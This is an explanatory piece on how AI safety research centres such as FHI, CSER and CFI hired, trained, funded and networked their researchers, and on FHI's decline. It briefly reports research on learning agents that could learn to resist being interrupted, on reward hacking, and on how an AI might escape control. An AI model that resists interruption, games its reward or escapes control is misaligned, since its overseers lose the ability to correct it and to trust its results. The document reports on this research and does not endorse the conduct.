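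Price recommends that scientists learn how reputation affects their own judgement and stop using words such as "crank" and "crackpot". That would help, but a new centre cannot make other scientists do it. The centre can ask a senior academic to put their name on the research. Curtis Berlinguette, the chemist who led the published account of the Google work, said on his university web page that his group liked risky projects such as cold fusion. A student in his group could work on cold fusion without having to defend the choice alone.

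### Who FHI could hire

Sandberg writes that FHI's jobs attracted great interest, but that the candidates often seemed too focused on a narrow topic and uninterested in connecting their work with other people's. Universities had trained them to work this way, because a doctoral student usually gets ahead by knowing more than anyone else about one small problem. FHI wanted people who would put that problem aside if another mattered more.

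The appointment panels narrowed the choice further by preferring conventional academic credentials, which usually meant a postdoctoral post at an elite university. According to Sandberg, this requirement harmed minorities and in some cases practically prevented FHI from hiring people from under-represented groups. The panels' caution is understandable, because an outsider can't easily tell an original thinker from a confused one in a subject without agreed standards, and a record of good jobs is at least some evidence. Requiring credentials also stops a director from simply hiring friends.

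A centre could give its panel better evidence by setting candidates a task, such as reading a paper from another discipline, finding its weakest step, and explaining how the paper affects their own research. An outside economist could judge the answer without being an expert on AI, and a candidate who only cared about one narrow topic would probably do badly.

Some people started at FHI in administration and moved into research. Carrick Flynn, who had a law degree from Yale, came as a volunteer, at first doing the most basic office tasks. By 2017, he was part of the AI governance programme. Most of FHI's really successful administrators joined its discussions and helped write papers, so the institute could see how they thought before giving them research to do. But only people with savings or other support can afford to volunteer. FHI also sometimes relied on its staff too heavily. Bostrom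 recalls one administrator working 21 or 22 hours a day for weeks at a time. He meant it as praise, but a centre that needs anyone to work those hours has too few administrators.

### What short contracts do to a team

FHI gave its researchers two- or three-year contracts. Sandberg says that dismissing someone was basically impossible within the university, so short contracts were the only way to part with people who didn't fit. They also let FHI hire people who might not work out. He estimates that "maybe about 30%" of recruits were offered an extension when their first contract ended.

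If a fraction *r* of researchers stay at each renewal, a group of *n* recruits shrinks to *nr* after one renewal and *nr*² after two. At 30 per cent, ten recruits become three and then 0.9. Sandberg gives no figure for second renewals. People who had already earned one extension were probably more likely to earn another, so the second row below assumes that 70 per cent of them did. Both rows assume that everyone who gets an offer accepts it and that the decisions are independent.

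| Assumed rate at the second renewal | Recruits | Left after one renewal | Left after two renewals | Chance that nobody is left after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | 10 | 3 | 0.9 | 39 per cent |
| 70 per cent | 10 | 3 | 2.1 | 9 per cent |

Researchers on two-year contracts reach their second renewal after four years. A director who hired ten people in 2026 would expect to still have one or two of them in 2031.

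The renewal rate also affects how much recruiting a centre has to do. If each contract has a 30 per cent chance of being renewed, a researcher on contracts of length *L* stays for an average of *L*/(1 − 0.3) years, which is 2.9 years on two-year contracts and 4.3 years on three-year ones. To stay the same size, a team of ten must therefore hire three or four people a year if it uses two-year contracts, and two or three if it uses three-year ones. In a university that is slow to make appointments, this can take up much of a director's time.

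Sandberg also credits short contracts with selecting people who loved the work rather than careerists. They probably also selected people who could take the risk. Someone with young children or a visa tied to the job might love the work just as much and still choose a permanent lectureship in an ordinary subject.

Short contracts discourage long projects too. Bostrom could spend five years on *Superintelligence* because he was the director. A researcher on a two-year contract would have been unwise to start such a book, especially since they would have spent part of the second year applying for their next job. Researchers whose renewal depends on the director may also hesitate to say that one of the director's favourite ideas is wrong, which is a serious problem for an institute that values intellectual honesty.

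FHI kept some institutional memory because Bostrom, Sandberg and Toby Ord stayed for most of its life. A new centre cannot count on its researchers staying that long. When a researcher leaves, others may find the published papers but not learn which approaches failed or why they were abandoned.

The benefits of short contracts come mainly from the first one, when the centre still knows little about the person. After watching someone work for two years, the centre learns less from a second short contract, which is just as hard on the researcher. A centre could offer two years at first and five to anyone it renews, and decide on renewal a year before the first contract ends. If it kept recruits at FHI's rate, three in ten would stay for seven years, long enough to finish a book or see a doctoral student through from start to finish. This needs seven years of funding, which few centres have.

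### Paying people to explore

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) could not find the kind of people it needed, so it eventually decided to train them. In 2018 it started the Research Scholars Programme, led by Owen Cotton-Barratt. In its launch notice, FHI planned about six salaried two-year posts, with separate applications for people at two levels of experience. According to FHI's *Research Scholars Programme*, the scholars would practise choosing what to work on by considering all of its long-term effects, a more general skill than a doctorate usually teaches.

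The programme gave scholars time and a salary and let them choose their own projects. It divided their research into six-week cycles, normally with something like a supervisor for each project, and reviewed their progress every quarter. Each scholar also had an advisory board and took on a major project in the second year. Competition for places was strong, as it was for FHI's shorter summer fellowships:

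| Intake | Applications | People who started | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research scholars, first group (2018) | About 150 | 9 | 6 per cent |
| Research scholars, second group | About 250 | 10 | 4 per cent |
| Summer fellowship, 2019 | About 90 | 11 | 12 per cent |
| Summer fellowship, 2020 | About 300 | 27 | 9 per cent |

FHI planned to take eight more research scholars in 2020. A few people had turned down offers, so the programme accepted a slightly larger share of applicants than these figures suggest. The manager said from memory that just under half of the successful applicants had been unknown to everyone on the selection committee. One member of the first group had not known any of the other eight even moderately well. This is encouraging in a small field, where a committee can easily choose people it has already met.

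The manager also described two mistakes that had kept otherwise qualified applicants from getting a place. Some explained the value of their ideas too narrowly and ignored the long term. Others seemed overconfident and overlooked likely obstacles. The first mistake resembles the complaint about FHI's ordinary job candidates, which suggests that wider advertising alone would not have solved the problem.

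*What FHI's Research Scholars Programme is like* includes comments from about 11 of the programme's first 19 scholars. They praised the freedom most, though several also found it the hardest part. One had to learn to "be my own manager". Another felt that talks and seminars took up too much of the first year, and a third had given fewer talks and attended fewer conferences than in a previous job. The programme's manager chose and lightly edited the comments while recruiting the next group, so less happy scholars may be missing. A centre could still easily act on these complaints, for example by assigning new scholars one project for the first few months and letting them choose the next.

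The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI)'s *Next steps for departing research scholars* covers ten people who left in the autumn of 2020, one more than joined in the first intake. Two kept their plans private. Of the other eight, three took jobs at FHI, working on biotechnology, AI safety and managing the scholars programme. Carina Prunkl took a postdoctoral fellowship at Oxford's new Institute for Ethics in AI, and another scholar became an analyst at a research centre on emerging technology. Ozzie Gooen received $200,000 to run his own research institute. The remaining two went back to study, one for a doctorate in autonomous machines and one for a master's degree in economics.

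Most of them therefore stayed in or near the field, at least at first. But a programme that picks nine people from 150 will probably pick some who would have done well anyway. FHI could have learned more by also following applicants who narrowly missed a place. The three who took jobs at FHI did so in the year its Faculty began to freeze hiring and fundraising.

Training people this way costs about as much as employing them. In May 2020, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of £1,298,023 for hiring more research scholars (*Future of Humanity Institute*, 2020). If that was meant to cover the planned eight people for two years, it came to about £81,000 per scholar per year. In 2021, Open Philanthropy gave the scholars programmes another $3.1 million.

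According to Good Ventures, training was already one of the largest items in the big 2018 award to FHI, along with attracting and keeping staff in biosecurity and AI governance. Part of the award depended on successful hiring. This is a reasonable condition, but it means a centre whose host limits appointments may lose funding as well as staff.

### Doctoral students with two homes

FHI also began paying for doctorates in 2018. The University of Oxford's *Future of Humanity Institute Scholarship Programme* offered up to eight scholarships to students starting in 2019–20. Each covered the full cost of the doctorate and included office space at FHI and the chance to join the scholars programme. Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* reports that the 2018 award would pay for up to eight graduate students. In February 2020, Open Philanthropy added $939,263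 for new doctoral places.

The students came from nearly every division of the university, including law, engineering, clinical medicine and zoology. Each could earn a degree in a discipline that other universities recognised while spending much of the week among people interested in long-run questions. An engineering student could still go on to an ordinary engineering job. FHI also didn't have to employ the students, so it could support a zoologist without asking a panel to appoint one to a philosophy faculty.

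The arrangement means a student has to meet two sets of expectations. A supervisor in economics may want a thesis that economists admire, while colleagues at the centre want an answer to a question that economists do not ask. Those colleagues may also leave before the student finishes. At a 30 per cent renewal rate, seven of ten new researchers on three-year contracts would be gone by the end of a student's third year. A doctoral student therefore needs a supervisor with a secure job, even if someone at the centre gives most of the advice. The student's place is also safer if it belongs to the department, because it does not depend on the centre staying open.

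### Master's degrees and short fellowships

Cambridge trains people earlier in their careers, through the master's degrees at its Institute for Technology and Humanity. Master's students usually pay fees, so a course can bring in money, whereas FHI's scholars programme only spent it. Teachers also get to know students over months before deciding whom to encourage towards a doctorate, so they can judge them better than they could from an interview.

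A course also needs material settled enough to teach and examine, and in 2005 there was hardly any on long-run questions about AI. There is much more now, but a syllabus may still make uncertain ideas seem established. Fees also exclude some able people, as short contracts do, so a centre that wants to find unusual candidates through a course will probably have to pay for some of them to attend.

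Short fellowships are the quickest way to find out whether someone is suited to the work. FHI's 2020 summer programme was remote and lasted six weeks. *Review of FHI's Summer Research Fellowship 2020* reports that the organisers interviewed about 50 of roughly 300 applicants and chose 27, who ranged from undergraduates to postdoctoral researchers. Most had a project and a mentor from FHI, CSER, GPI, OpenAI or Open Philanthropy, so a fellow could get advice from someone FHI could not have hired. Together the 27 fellows spent 162 weeks on the programme, less time than two research scholars spent in two years.

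Organisations outside universities now do much of this training. GovAI runs fellowships in AI governance, and ERA, based in Cambridge, runs a programme for people who want to work on risks from AI. MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, works mainly on technical AI safety. These organisations can choose people without a faculty's appointment panel, but they cannot award degrees, so someone who wants an academic career will still need a university.

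*MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports results from this kind of training. The extension gave selected scholars four more months after the main programme, and it grew from 26 people in the previous round to 36, in London, Berkeley and elsewhere. About five months after it ended, 75 per cent had published a paper, a blog post or code (27 people, if the figure covers all 36 scholars), and 57 per cent of the published work had been accepted by a conference.

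That is a lot of output from people new to research, though the organisers collected the figures themselves and a blog post is much easier to publish than a paper. Short fellowships also favour certain questions. A fellow can test an existing AI model and report the results within a few months, while someone who takes on a broad question about society may have nothing to publish by the end. If these fellowships become the usual way into the field, people who are good at slow, uncertain work may never enter it. University centres therefore have a good reason to give their own places to such people.

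### Losing people to AI companies

A centre that trains people well also makes them attractive to employers with more money. In April 2026, Google DeepMind recruited Henry Shevlin, the associate director for education at CFI, for a post titled "Philosopher". According to Mint, he was to start in May and work on machine consciousness, relationships between people and AI, and preparation for artificial general intelligence. He would continue his teaching and research at Cambridge part-time. Allan Dafoe, GovAI's founder, had joined the same company in 2021.

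Neither man had to give up his subject. In 2005, a philosopher who wanted to study machine minds could not have expected a technology company to pay for it. Companies now offer such philosophers a salary and a way out of the reputation trap, so universities can no longer assume that researchers will accept insecure contracts for lack of alternatives.

Cambridge's 2026 advertisement for a research associate at CSER offers at most £46,049, and an associate director would earn more. Mint gives no salary for Shevlin's new post. If on-costs are 30 per cent and overheads 50 per cent, a researcher at the top of the advertised scale costs about £90,000 a year. If a company offered that researcher twice the salary, matching it would raise the cost to about £180,000, enough to employ two people on the old salary. Colleagues still on that salary would have good reason to complain.

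The difference in resources is probably even larger. CFI's original grant of about £1 million a year would not pay to train one leading AI model. Someone who studies how people form relationships with AI systems could learn a lot inside a company that builds them and sees how millions of people use them. Shevlin himself mentioned the "resources and urgency" of working inside a leading laboratory.

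Universities can still offer researchers the freedom to choose their questions and publish their answers, students to work with and, for a few, a permanent job. These matter most to researchers who want to criticise the industry or work on problems with no commercial use. A centre that offers these researchers only two-year contracts loses one of its few advantages over industry.

Some departures may be good for the field. If Shevlin or Dafoe improves an important decision at DeepMind, that could matter more than several papers. But the centre still has to replace a teacher and perhaps the supervisor of several students. Because a researcher may leave with only a few weeks' notice, it would be sensible for centres to give every doctoral student a second supervisor and make sure that at least two people understand each major project.

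### Joint posts

Shevlin's arrangement lets Cambridge keep some of his time. Oxford refused Dafoe a similar arrangement in 2021, but he left the university anyway. The cases differ, because Dafoe was leading a research programme and DeepMind wanted him for a senior position.

The best reason to allow a joint post with a company is that the centre may otherwise lose the person completely. Students keep a teacher who knows how a leading company works, and the academic keeps a way back to academia if the company changes its plans. The company may also benefit, because someone with another income and a professional reputation outside the company can more easily disagree with it. When an academic goes part-time, the centre can put the money it saves towards hiring someone younger.

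There are also good reasons to refuse. Someone whose main salary comes from an AI company has a reason not to criticise it, and outsiders may doubt even that person's honest conclusions. A researcher may know from confidential work at the company that a student's project is mistaken, but be unable to explain why. When a product launch is urgent, the researcher will usually put it ahead of reading a doctoral student's draft chapter.

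These problems are worst for a director, who speaks for the whole centre and decides which projects it supports. A university could reasonably let a lecturer work part-time for an AI company but refuse the same arrangement to the head of a centre that studies that company. For other staff, the university could write conditions into the contract. They would declare the company job in every relevant paper and talk, and would not supervise or examine research about the company. The company would agree in writing that it has no right to delay or veto university work.

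A centre also needs researchers who take no money from AI companies, because a contract cannot make someone criticise their own employer. If half of its senior staff held joint posts with AI companies, even a careful report on those companies would be hard to trust.

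## Connecting a small group with other researchers

A centre needs far more people than it can employ. Even FHI's 40 staff could not cover computer science, law, economics and philosophy, so the institute relied heavily on outside associates. A centre has to find such people, give them a reason to work on its questions, and keep them interested after a visit ends.

### Conferences

In 2008 FHI held a conference on global catastrophic risks, meaning dangers that could seriously harm people across the world. AI was one of several topics. The speakers included Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that worked on risks from AI outside the universities. Sandberg considers the conference an important milestone in building an academic community to reduce such risks. That same year Bostrom and Milan Ćirković published a collection of essays on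 the subject, which people who had missed the conference could read and cite.

FHI's later conferences were narrower. The first Winter Intelligence conference, in January 2011, let AI developers criticise Bostrom's argument years before he published it. FHI held the second in Oxford in December 2012 alongside AGI-12, a conference for researchers working on artificial general intelligence. FHI's own conference on the effects of such systems came straight afterwards. The timing helped because many of the people FHI most wanted to persuade were already in the city, and few of them would have travelled from overseas just for a conference on why their work might be dangerous.

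The 2015 conference in Puerto Rico had the clearest results. The Future of Life Institute organised it with help from CSER, and FHI's researchers took part. It led to the open letter that thousands of people signed, and in the same year the Future of Life Institute awarded its first research grants, including the $1.8 million for FHI's researchers. Cremer and Kemp (2021) report in *Democratising Risk* that the Future of Life Institute began with a $10 million donation from Elon Musk. A scientist who became interested at the conference could therefore sign the letter and then apply for money to start work. It is hard to separate the effect of the meeting from that of the money, but if a conference offers neither a task nor a grant, most of the people it persuades probably lose interest within a few weeks.

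### Papers that sceptics would read

Conferences in Oxford could not convince AI developers who doubted that AI safety was a science. Those developers judged one another by papers at their own conferences, where AI researchers review the submissions. To publish there, FHI's researchers had to turn a general worry into a problem that a reviewer could check.

For example, people worried that a very capable machine might resist being switched off. In 2016 Stuart Armstrong of FHI and Laurent Orseau presented the paper *Safely interruptible agents* at a conference on uncertainty in AI. A program that learns from rewards may collect fewer of them when someone interrupts it, so it could learn to avoid interruptions. The technical question is which learning methods prevent this, and a reviewer can check the answer without believing that anyone will ever build a superintelligent machine.

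*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, did the same for a wider set of worries. It set out five research problems, including "reward hacking", in which a program scores well without doing what its designers wanted. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller credit the 2016 paper with turning philosophers' concerns into a technical agenda.

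This approach seems to have worked, since safety papers are now common at the leading machine-learning conferences, although researchers at AI companies wrote many of them. It works less well for questions that do not lead to a proof or an experiment. Reviewers who specialise in learning algorithms would be little help with a paper on how governments should share power over AI, and its author would do better to look for critics among political scientists.

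### Blogs, forums and newspapers

FHI started a group blog, *Overcoming Bias*, in November 2006. It hosted discussions of rationality and the future for years before becoming the personal blog of Robin Hanson, an economist and FHI associate. LessWrong, an online forum that many AI safety researchers now use, grew out of it. A blog costs almost nothing to run, and a student with no academic contacts can join the discussion. *Overcoming Bias* may have brought more new people into the subject than any of FHI's conferences, though nobody can count them reliably.

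Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes the benefits and drawbacks of the field's online forums. On LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, researchers hold detailed discussions and get replies much faster than they would from a journal. But LessWrong also hosts posts about transhumanism, and its members have endorsed some poorly supported claims about how AI systems will reason. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has written that such claims lead some established academics to think the forum's users are confident and ignorant. The Alignment Forum is hard for outsiders to join, since its moderators do not consider a job in AI alignment enough for membership. A centre that relies on these forums may therefore recruit enthusiastic students but put off the professors who could supervise them.

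FHI never had trouble getting newspaper coverage. According to Sandberg, its staff often worried about getting too much, because interviews took time and reporters' misunderstandings spread. For example, after Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković wrote about why advanced alien civilisations might lie dormant for billions of years, a British tabloid warned its readers that robotic aliens were preparing to return. Popular YouTube channels also turned several of the institute's papers into animations.

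FHI was less successful within its own university. Bostrom spoke at the United Nations in October 2015, but Sandberg admits the institute did too little to build a stable relationship with its faculty. Several times, its staff misjudged how other parts of the university would react to a message. Sandberg recommends finding friendly "translators" who understand both groups. A new centre could look for a translator before hiring a press officer.

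### Advisers and projects

Well-known advisers are another inexpensive way to reach people. CSER's advisory board included Musk, Stephen Hawking and David Chalmers. A professor who has never heard of a centre may answer its email if the email lists a famous adviser. But advisers have other jobs, and it is hard to tell from a list of names how much advice they gave.

CFI relied more on shared work. Price called its ten or so projects the "root structure" of a new community, because they were meant to connect researchers in many fields with questions about AI. For example, a centre starting a project on AI and democracy needs a political scientist. Someone who might never attend a conference on superintelligence may accept a paid project on elections, then publish with the centre, mention the work to colleagues and perhaps supervise a student on it. Computer scientists could join through CFI's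 work on making machine-learning systems' decisions understandable, and philosophers of science through other projects.

Price also used an article in the newsletter of the European Philosophy of Science Association to invite visiting scholars and new partners to join. The newsletter's readers were more likely to know about theories of explanation than about AI safety, so the article could reach people LessWrong would not.

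A joint project creates stronger ties than a conference because people have to solve a problem together over several years. It also costs much more, and the collaboration can end when the grant does. A political scientist who joins a project, for example, still has a career in political science and may return to other topics if nobody funds the next one. A centre can reduce this risk by choosing questions that the partner's own discipline would value, although these may not be the ones the centre cares about most.

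### How new fields form

*A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (Frickel and Gross, 2005) gives a more general account of why some new fields succeed. Frickel and Gross, both sociologists, studied groups of researchers who pursue a shared programme against resistance from their colleagues. They proposed that a movement is more likely to begin when high-status people are unhappy with the main ideas of the day. It is more likely to succeed if it has money, jobs and prestige, if its members have places where they can spend time with possible recruits, and if they present their ideas in ways that matter to other researchers. Frickel discusses these four conditions with Luke Muehlhauser in an interview, *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser, 2014).

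The condition about status fits CSER, since Rees and Price were eminent and thought fear of ridicule was keeping scientists away from serious risks. It also fits Russell's centre at Berkeley, but it fits the beginning of the field less well. Yudkowsky worked outside the universities, and Bostrom began with a three-year institute with few staff. Senior academics seem to have done more to make the subject respectable than to start it.

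FHI could not expand much without money. But its largest grants came after *Superintelligence* had succeeded, so the institute's success also helped bring in money. That makes it difficult to use FHI as evidence that resources produce success.

The third condition is easier to apply to a new centre. Understanding Society's *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014) lists the meeting places Frickel and Gross had in mind, such as laboratories, conferences, research retreats and academic departments. CHAI had doctoral students close by from the start, while FHI had to create its own meeting places, including the Research Scholars Programme and its summer fellowships. LessWrong suggests that some of this contact can take place online, which may encourage a founder with no department.

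FHI and CFI also met the fourth condition. Armstrong and Orseau presented a fear about superintelligence as a problem in learning theory, and CFI's founders talked about AI's benefits and present harms as well as its distant dangers. Both approaches reached people who would have ignored a talk about human extinction.

The conditions match fairly well, but they are broad, and almost any surviving field will have had some money and a few prestigious supporters. Frickel and Gross also studied failed movements, whereas the record of AI research centres consists mostly of those that found a host and funding. The blog Understanding Society argues that their account is less a general theory than a set of generalisations, and that it needs more detail about how particular institutions and networks change what people think. Frickel told Muehlhauser that little can be learned about broader patterns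 from case studies, and that if the theory was a recipe for building a field, the product was "still under development".

The theory is not a test of whether a movement's ideas are true. Frickel thinks that new ideas are necessary but not sufficient, and that scientists underestimate how much organised support matters. A founder can accept this and still worry that good organisation might help a mistaken idea spread.

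### How separate the communities are

A new field with its own forums, courses and funders may stop needing anyone outside it. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, examined this in a 2024 article for the journal *First Monday*. They describe AI safety as an epistemic community, a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Four activities sustain it: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and competitions with cash prizes.

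Ahmed and colleagues use an imaginary computer science student to illustrate how these activities fit together. The student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the online forums and decides to work on risks from AI. After joining a technology company, the student keeps reading research on the same forums. The community can therefore keep influencing members who work elsewhere, and they can take its ideas into companies, universities and government. However, the researchers deliberately focus on one community, so their analysis cannot show whether AI safety is more closed than other young fields.

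Roytburg and Miller compared the AI safety and AI ethics communities by studying who writes papers with whom. AI ethics concentrates on harms from existing systems, such as unfair decisions about jobs or loans. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used a keyword search and a language model, in that order, to narrow these to 6,442 papers about safety or ethics. They labelled each paper as safety, ethics or mixed based on its vocabulary, and labelled each author based on their papers. The analysis of co-authors covered the 4,564 people with at least two papers.

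In the study, 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one community. The figure was 73.5 per cent for safety researchers and 68.2 per cent for ethics researchers. The overall figure is higher than both because each collaboration across the divide is counted once for each community but only once in the total. For every 100 such collaborations, the percentages imply about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, which is 491 out of 591, or 83.1 per cent. If researchers had ignored the divide when choosing co-authors, about half of the collaborations would still have stayed within one community.

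The calculation works only if everyone belongs to one of two groups. But 51 per cent of the 4,564 authors had used the vocabulary of both fields and counted as mixed, so Roytburg and Miller seem to have either left these people out or assigned each to one group. Either way, the figure of 83.1 per cent gives a poor idea of how many people already work on both subjects.

The method also creates some of the separation it measures. It labels researchers by their papers, so two people who always write together will get the same label whatever their interests. The divide is probably real, but smaller than the headline figure.

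Roytburg and Miller also looked for the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher. They compared the results with those from two artificial networks. In one, they kept all the collaborations but shuffled the safety and ethics labels. In the other, they kept each person's number of co-authors but changed who worked with whom.

| Measure | Actual network | Labels shuffled | Co-authors changed |
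|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest chains that pass through the best-connected 1 per cent of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Shortest chains that pass through the best-connected 5 per cent of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Safety and ethics researchers connected within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% | Not given |

Roytburg and Miller write in their abstract that 5 per cent of papers account for more than 85 per cent of the links between the communities, but they measured this for authors, not papers. The figure is also less striking than it sounds, because it hardly changes when the labels are random. A few people with many co-authors link the whole network, and they would connect almost any two groups within it. The last row is better evidence of a divide, since fewer safety and ethics researchers are within reach of each other than would be expected by chance.

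When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations that stayed within one community rose to 90.7 per cent. One well-connected researcher who publishes in both fields may therefore do more to join them than a large conference would. A centre that depends on such a person should introduce their collaborators to its other staff before the person leaves.

Co-authorship doesn't show whether researchers read one another's work or care about the same problems. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers with those of 1,780 safety papers. They grouped the papers by topic with software, then classified the risks and proposed remedies by hand. Ethics papers dealt more with injustice and harms that had already happened, while safety papers focused on what more capable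 systems might do. But researchers in both fields worried about AI systems that nobody could inspect, results that others could not reproduce, and inadequate regulation.

Some of the contrast may come from how Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh chose the papers. The ethics papers all came from two conferences, while many of the safety papers came from the websites of selected organisations and individuals. The organisations included FHI, CSER, GPI, GovAI and CHAI, but not CFI. A different choice of conferences and organisations could have made the two subjects look more or less alike.

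Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways the communities deal with their disagreements. People can attack the other side, ignore it, or attend the same conference but sit in separate sessions. The fourth approach, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend, is to look for problems the communities can solve together while admitting what they still disagree about. Reproducibility is a good candidate. If a company withdraws a model, researchers who tested it for racial bias and researchers who tested it for deception can no longer repeat their experiments. They could campaign together for lasting access to old models without agreeing on which danger is worse.

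Roytburg and Miller suggest a joint test in which an AI model must both resist attempts to misuse it and treat different groups of people fairly. A university centre could arrange such work more easily than most organisations if it employs people from both communities. They need a joint project, not just a shared building, and someone from each community has to help decide what counts as success.

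### Shared beliefs and a few funders

Cremer and Kemp, one of whom worked at FHI and the other at CSER, made a more fundamental criticism from inside the field. They argue that the study of existential risk grew out of an unusual set of moral beliefs, which they call the "techno-utopian approach", and that these beliefs still limit the questions its researchers ask. The first is that people should explore ways of becoming more than human. The second is that the best future contains the greatest total well-being, so adding more happy people makes it better. The third is that effects on the distant future can matter more than the needs of people alive today.

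Cremer and Kemp begin with the definition of existential risk. If the term includes losing humanity's potential, a researcher who uses it has to assume something about what a good future would contain. Bostrom's classification treats a permanent failure to reach advanced technology as an existential catastrophe. A billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress would therefore count as one, just as extinction in a nuclear war would. Many people would reject this comparison. Cremer and Kemp conclude that researchers who rely on the definition may study the wrong dangers or recommend policies that the public would not accept.

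Cremer and Kemp cite a survey as evidence that these beliefs are unusual. Only 23.6 per cent of the philosophers surveyed favoured consequentialism, the view that only results make actions right or wrong. They also note that in May 2021, two of Bostrom's papers on existential risk had 1,046 citations between them, while a 2018 paper that offered a different framework had 24. They admit that this comparison is imperfect. Bostrom's papers had been out for much longer, and researchers may cite a definition without sharing its author's moral views.

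The funding was also concentrated. Cremer and Kemp calculated that by December 2021 Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on risks from advanced AI, though not all of it concerned existential risk. The main centres were in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area. Some of the research's wealthy donors also held advisory positions, as Musk did at CSER, and a donor in that position can influence a centre both by choosing to fund it and by commenting on its plans.

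Transformer, an online publication about AI, has more recently made a similar complaint about AI safety. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, so the publication is criticising the circle that pays for it. Between January 2024 and the article's publication, Coefficient Giving spent more than $205 million on groups preparing for transformative AI. Researchers, grant-makers and company staff often live in the same few cities and share friends, offices and sometimes partners. In such a small circle, people can easily mistake a popular assumption for a well-tested one.

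One example is mechanistic interpretability, the detailed study of an AI model's internal parts. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks the enthusiasm for it is misguided and comes partly from the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers. Some researchers in language processing complain that newcomers ignore the mainstream academic literature and reinvent its methods. But students also have ordinary reasons to choose this topic, since it has many advisers and they can experiment on existing models, so its popularity alone isn't proof that funders have distorted the field.

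Funders can narrow the questions researchers study even without giving orders. Sandberg recalls that Open Philanthropy's money was generous and unrestricted, and that the foundation already agreed with FHI's mission. FHI had this freedom because its researchers wanted roughly what the funder wanted. A group with different beliefs might have had the same freedom with a grant, but it would have been less likely to get one. Applicants can also learn which topics win grants and change their proposals before anyone asks them to.

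Adding funders helps only if, unlike Amlin at FHI, they are willing to pay for research on the centre's own questions. The field depends on rich donors, but Ahmed and colleagues point out that it remained strong after 2022, when the bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX ended the Future Fund, a large new source of grants. A centre that had planned its budget around that fund could still have closed.

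Defenders of the field can reply that outsiders stayed away first. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics considered researchers worried about existential risks from AI "very fringe". The field worked almost alone for close to a decade, so its members had little choice but to read, fund and hire one another. This explains how the small group formed, but it is a weaker defence now that students and established academics want to join. Krueger says he asked non-academic researchers why they did not publish at ordinary machine-learning conferences, and a common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

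A small group arguably needs common ground, because people who kept debating whether the distant future matters would struggle to finish a paper about AI. Close ties also save time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to assess someone he already knew. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety group Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in such a fast-changing field.

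That argument justifies agreeing on a research question, but people can do that without sharing a moral outlook. Cremer and Kemp recommend separating the study of how humanity might die out from the study of how bad that would be. For example, a centre could ask someone who rejects its founders' view of the future to join a project on how an AI system might escape control. The collaborators would have to agree on what counts as an escape and what evidence would change their minds, but not on how many people should live in the next billion years.

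## Staying in the university, leaving it or closing

FHI had readers, donors and associates in many countries, but it could not hire anyone without Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. That relationship broke down when the institute was at its largest. GovAI, which had developed within FHI, left the university in 2021, and GPI closed in 2025. CSER and CFI have stayed in the University of Cambridge and become more like a department, with their own students and lecturers.

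### How FHI grew and then shrank

The £13.3 million that Open Philanthropy awarded FHI in 2018 was then the largest donation in the Faculty's history. If a researcher costs £81,600 a year, the middle estimate for Cambridge in 2026, the grant would have paid 40 people for about four years. FHI grew to about 40 staff before the pandemic, with desks wherever they would fit, but it never spent a large part of the grant. Sandberg blames the Faculty, which had too few administrators to handle the hiring and later froze it.

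*Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a magazine history by Ough that draws on interviews with former staff, reports that by this time FHI was bigger than the faculty it belonged to and employed far more non-philosophers than philosophers. Even small payments took a long time. FHI's administrators once had to read and write 308 emails to get a small grant into the institute's account after the funder and the university had both approved it, and they jokingly made this a unit of work called "the Oxford".

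Sandberg writes that the Faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising from 2020. Ough dates the hiring freeze to late that year and attributes it to the university, so it is unclear who made the decision. FHI occasionally negotiated an exception, but its researchers had contracts of two or three years, so a freeze could empty the institute without any dismissals. If FHI had renewed its usual 30 per cent of contracts and replaced nobody, a group of 40 would have shrunk to 12 within three years.

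FHI's decline had more than one cause. Its largest team left with GovAI in 2021, and by June 2022 FHI had no more staff than in 2017. That month it also lost Tanya Singh, an administrator who had sometimes worked 22 hours a day. The Faculty lent FHI a part-time replacement, who covered a fraction of Singh's hours. In the same year, FHI became unable to update its own website.

The restrictions affected research too. Early in the pandemic, Jan Kulveit of FHI led a project that forecast the spread of COVID-19. He wanted to extend it to the whole world and warn governments about a possible second wave, and a donor offered to pay. But some of the money would have gone to outside software engineers, and the university's rules made the grant too difficult to accept, so the larger project never started.

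In January 2023 Bostrom, FHI's director, learned that a critic was about to publish an email from 1996 in which he had called Black people less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. He published it himself with an apology, which some of his staff disapproved of. The university suspended him while it investigated and forbade him to contact his colleagues. The staff wanted to know what would happen to the institute, but the university would discuss that only with Bostrom, as director. In August the university told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere, and he returned to work.

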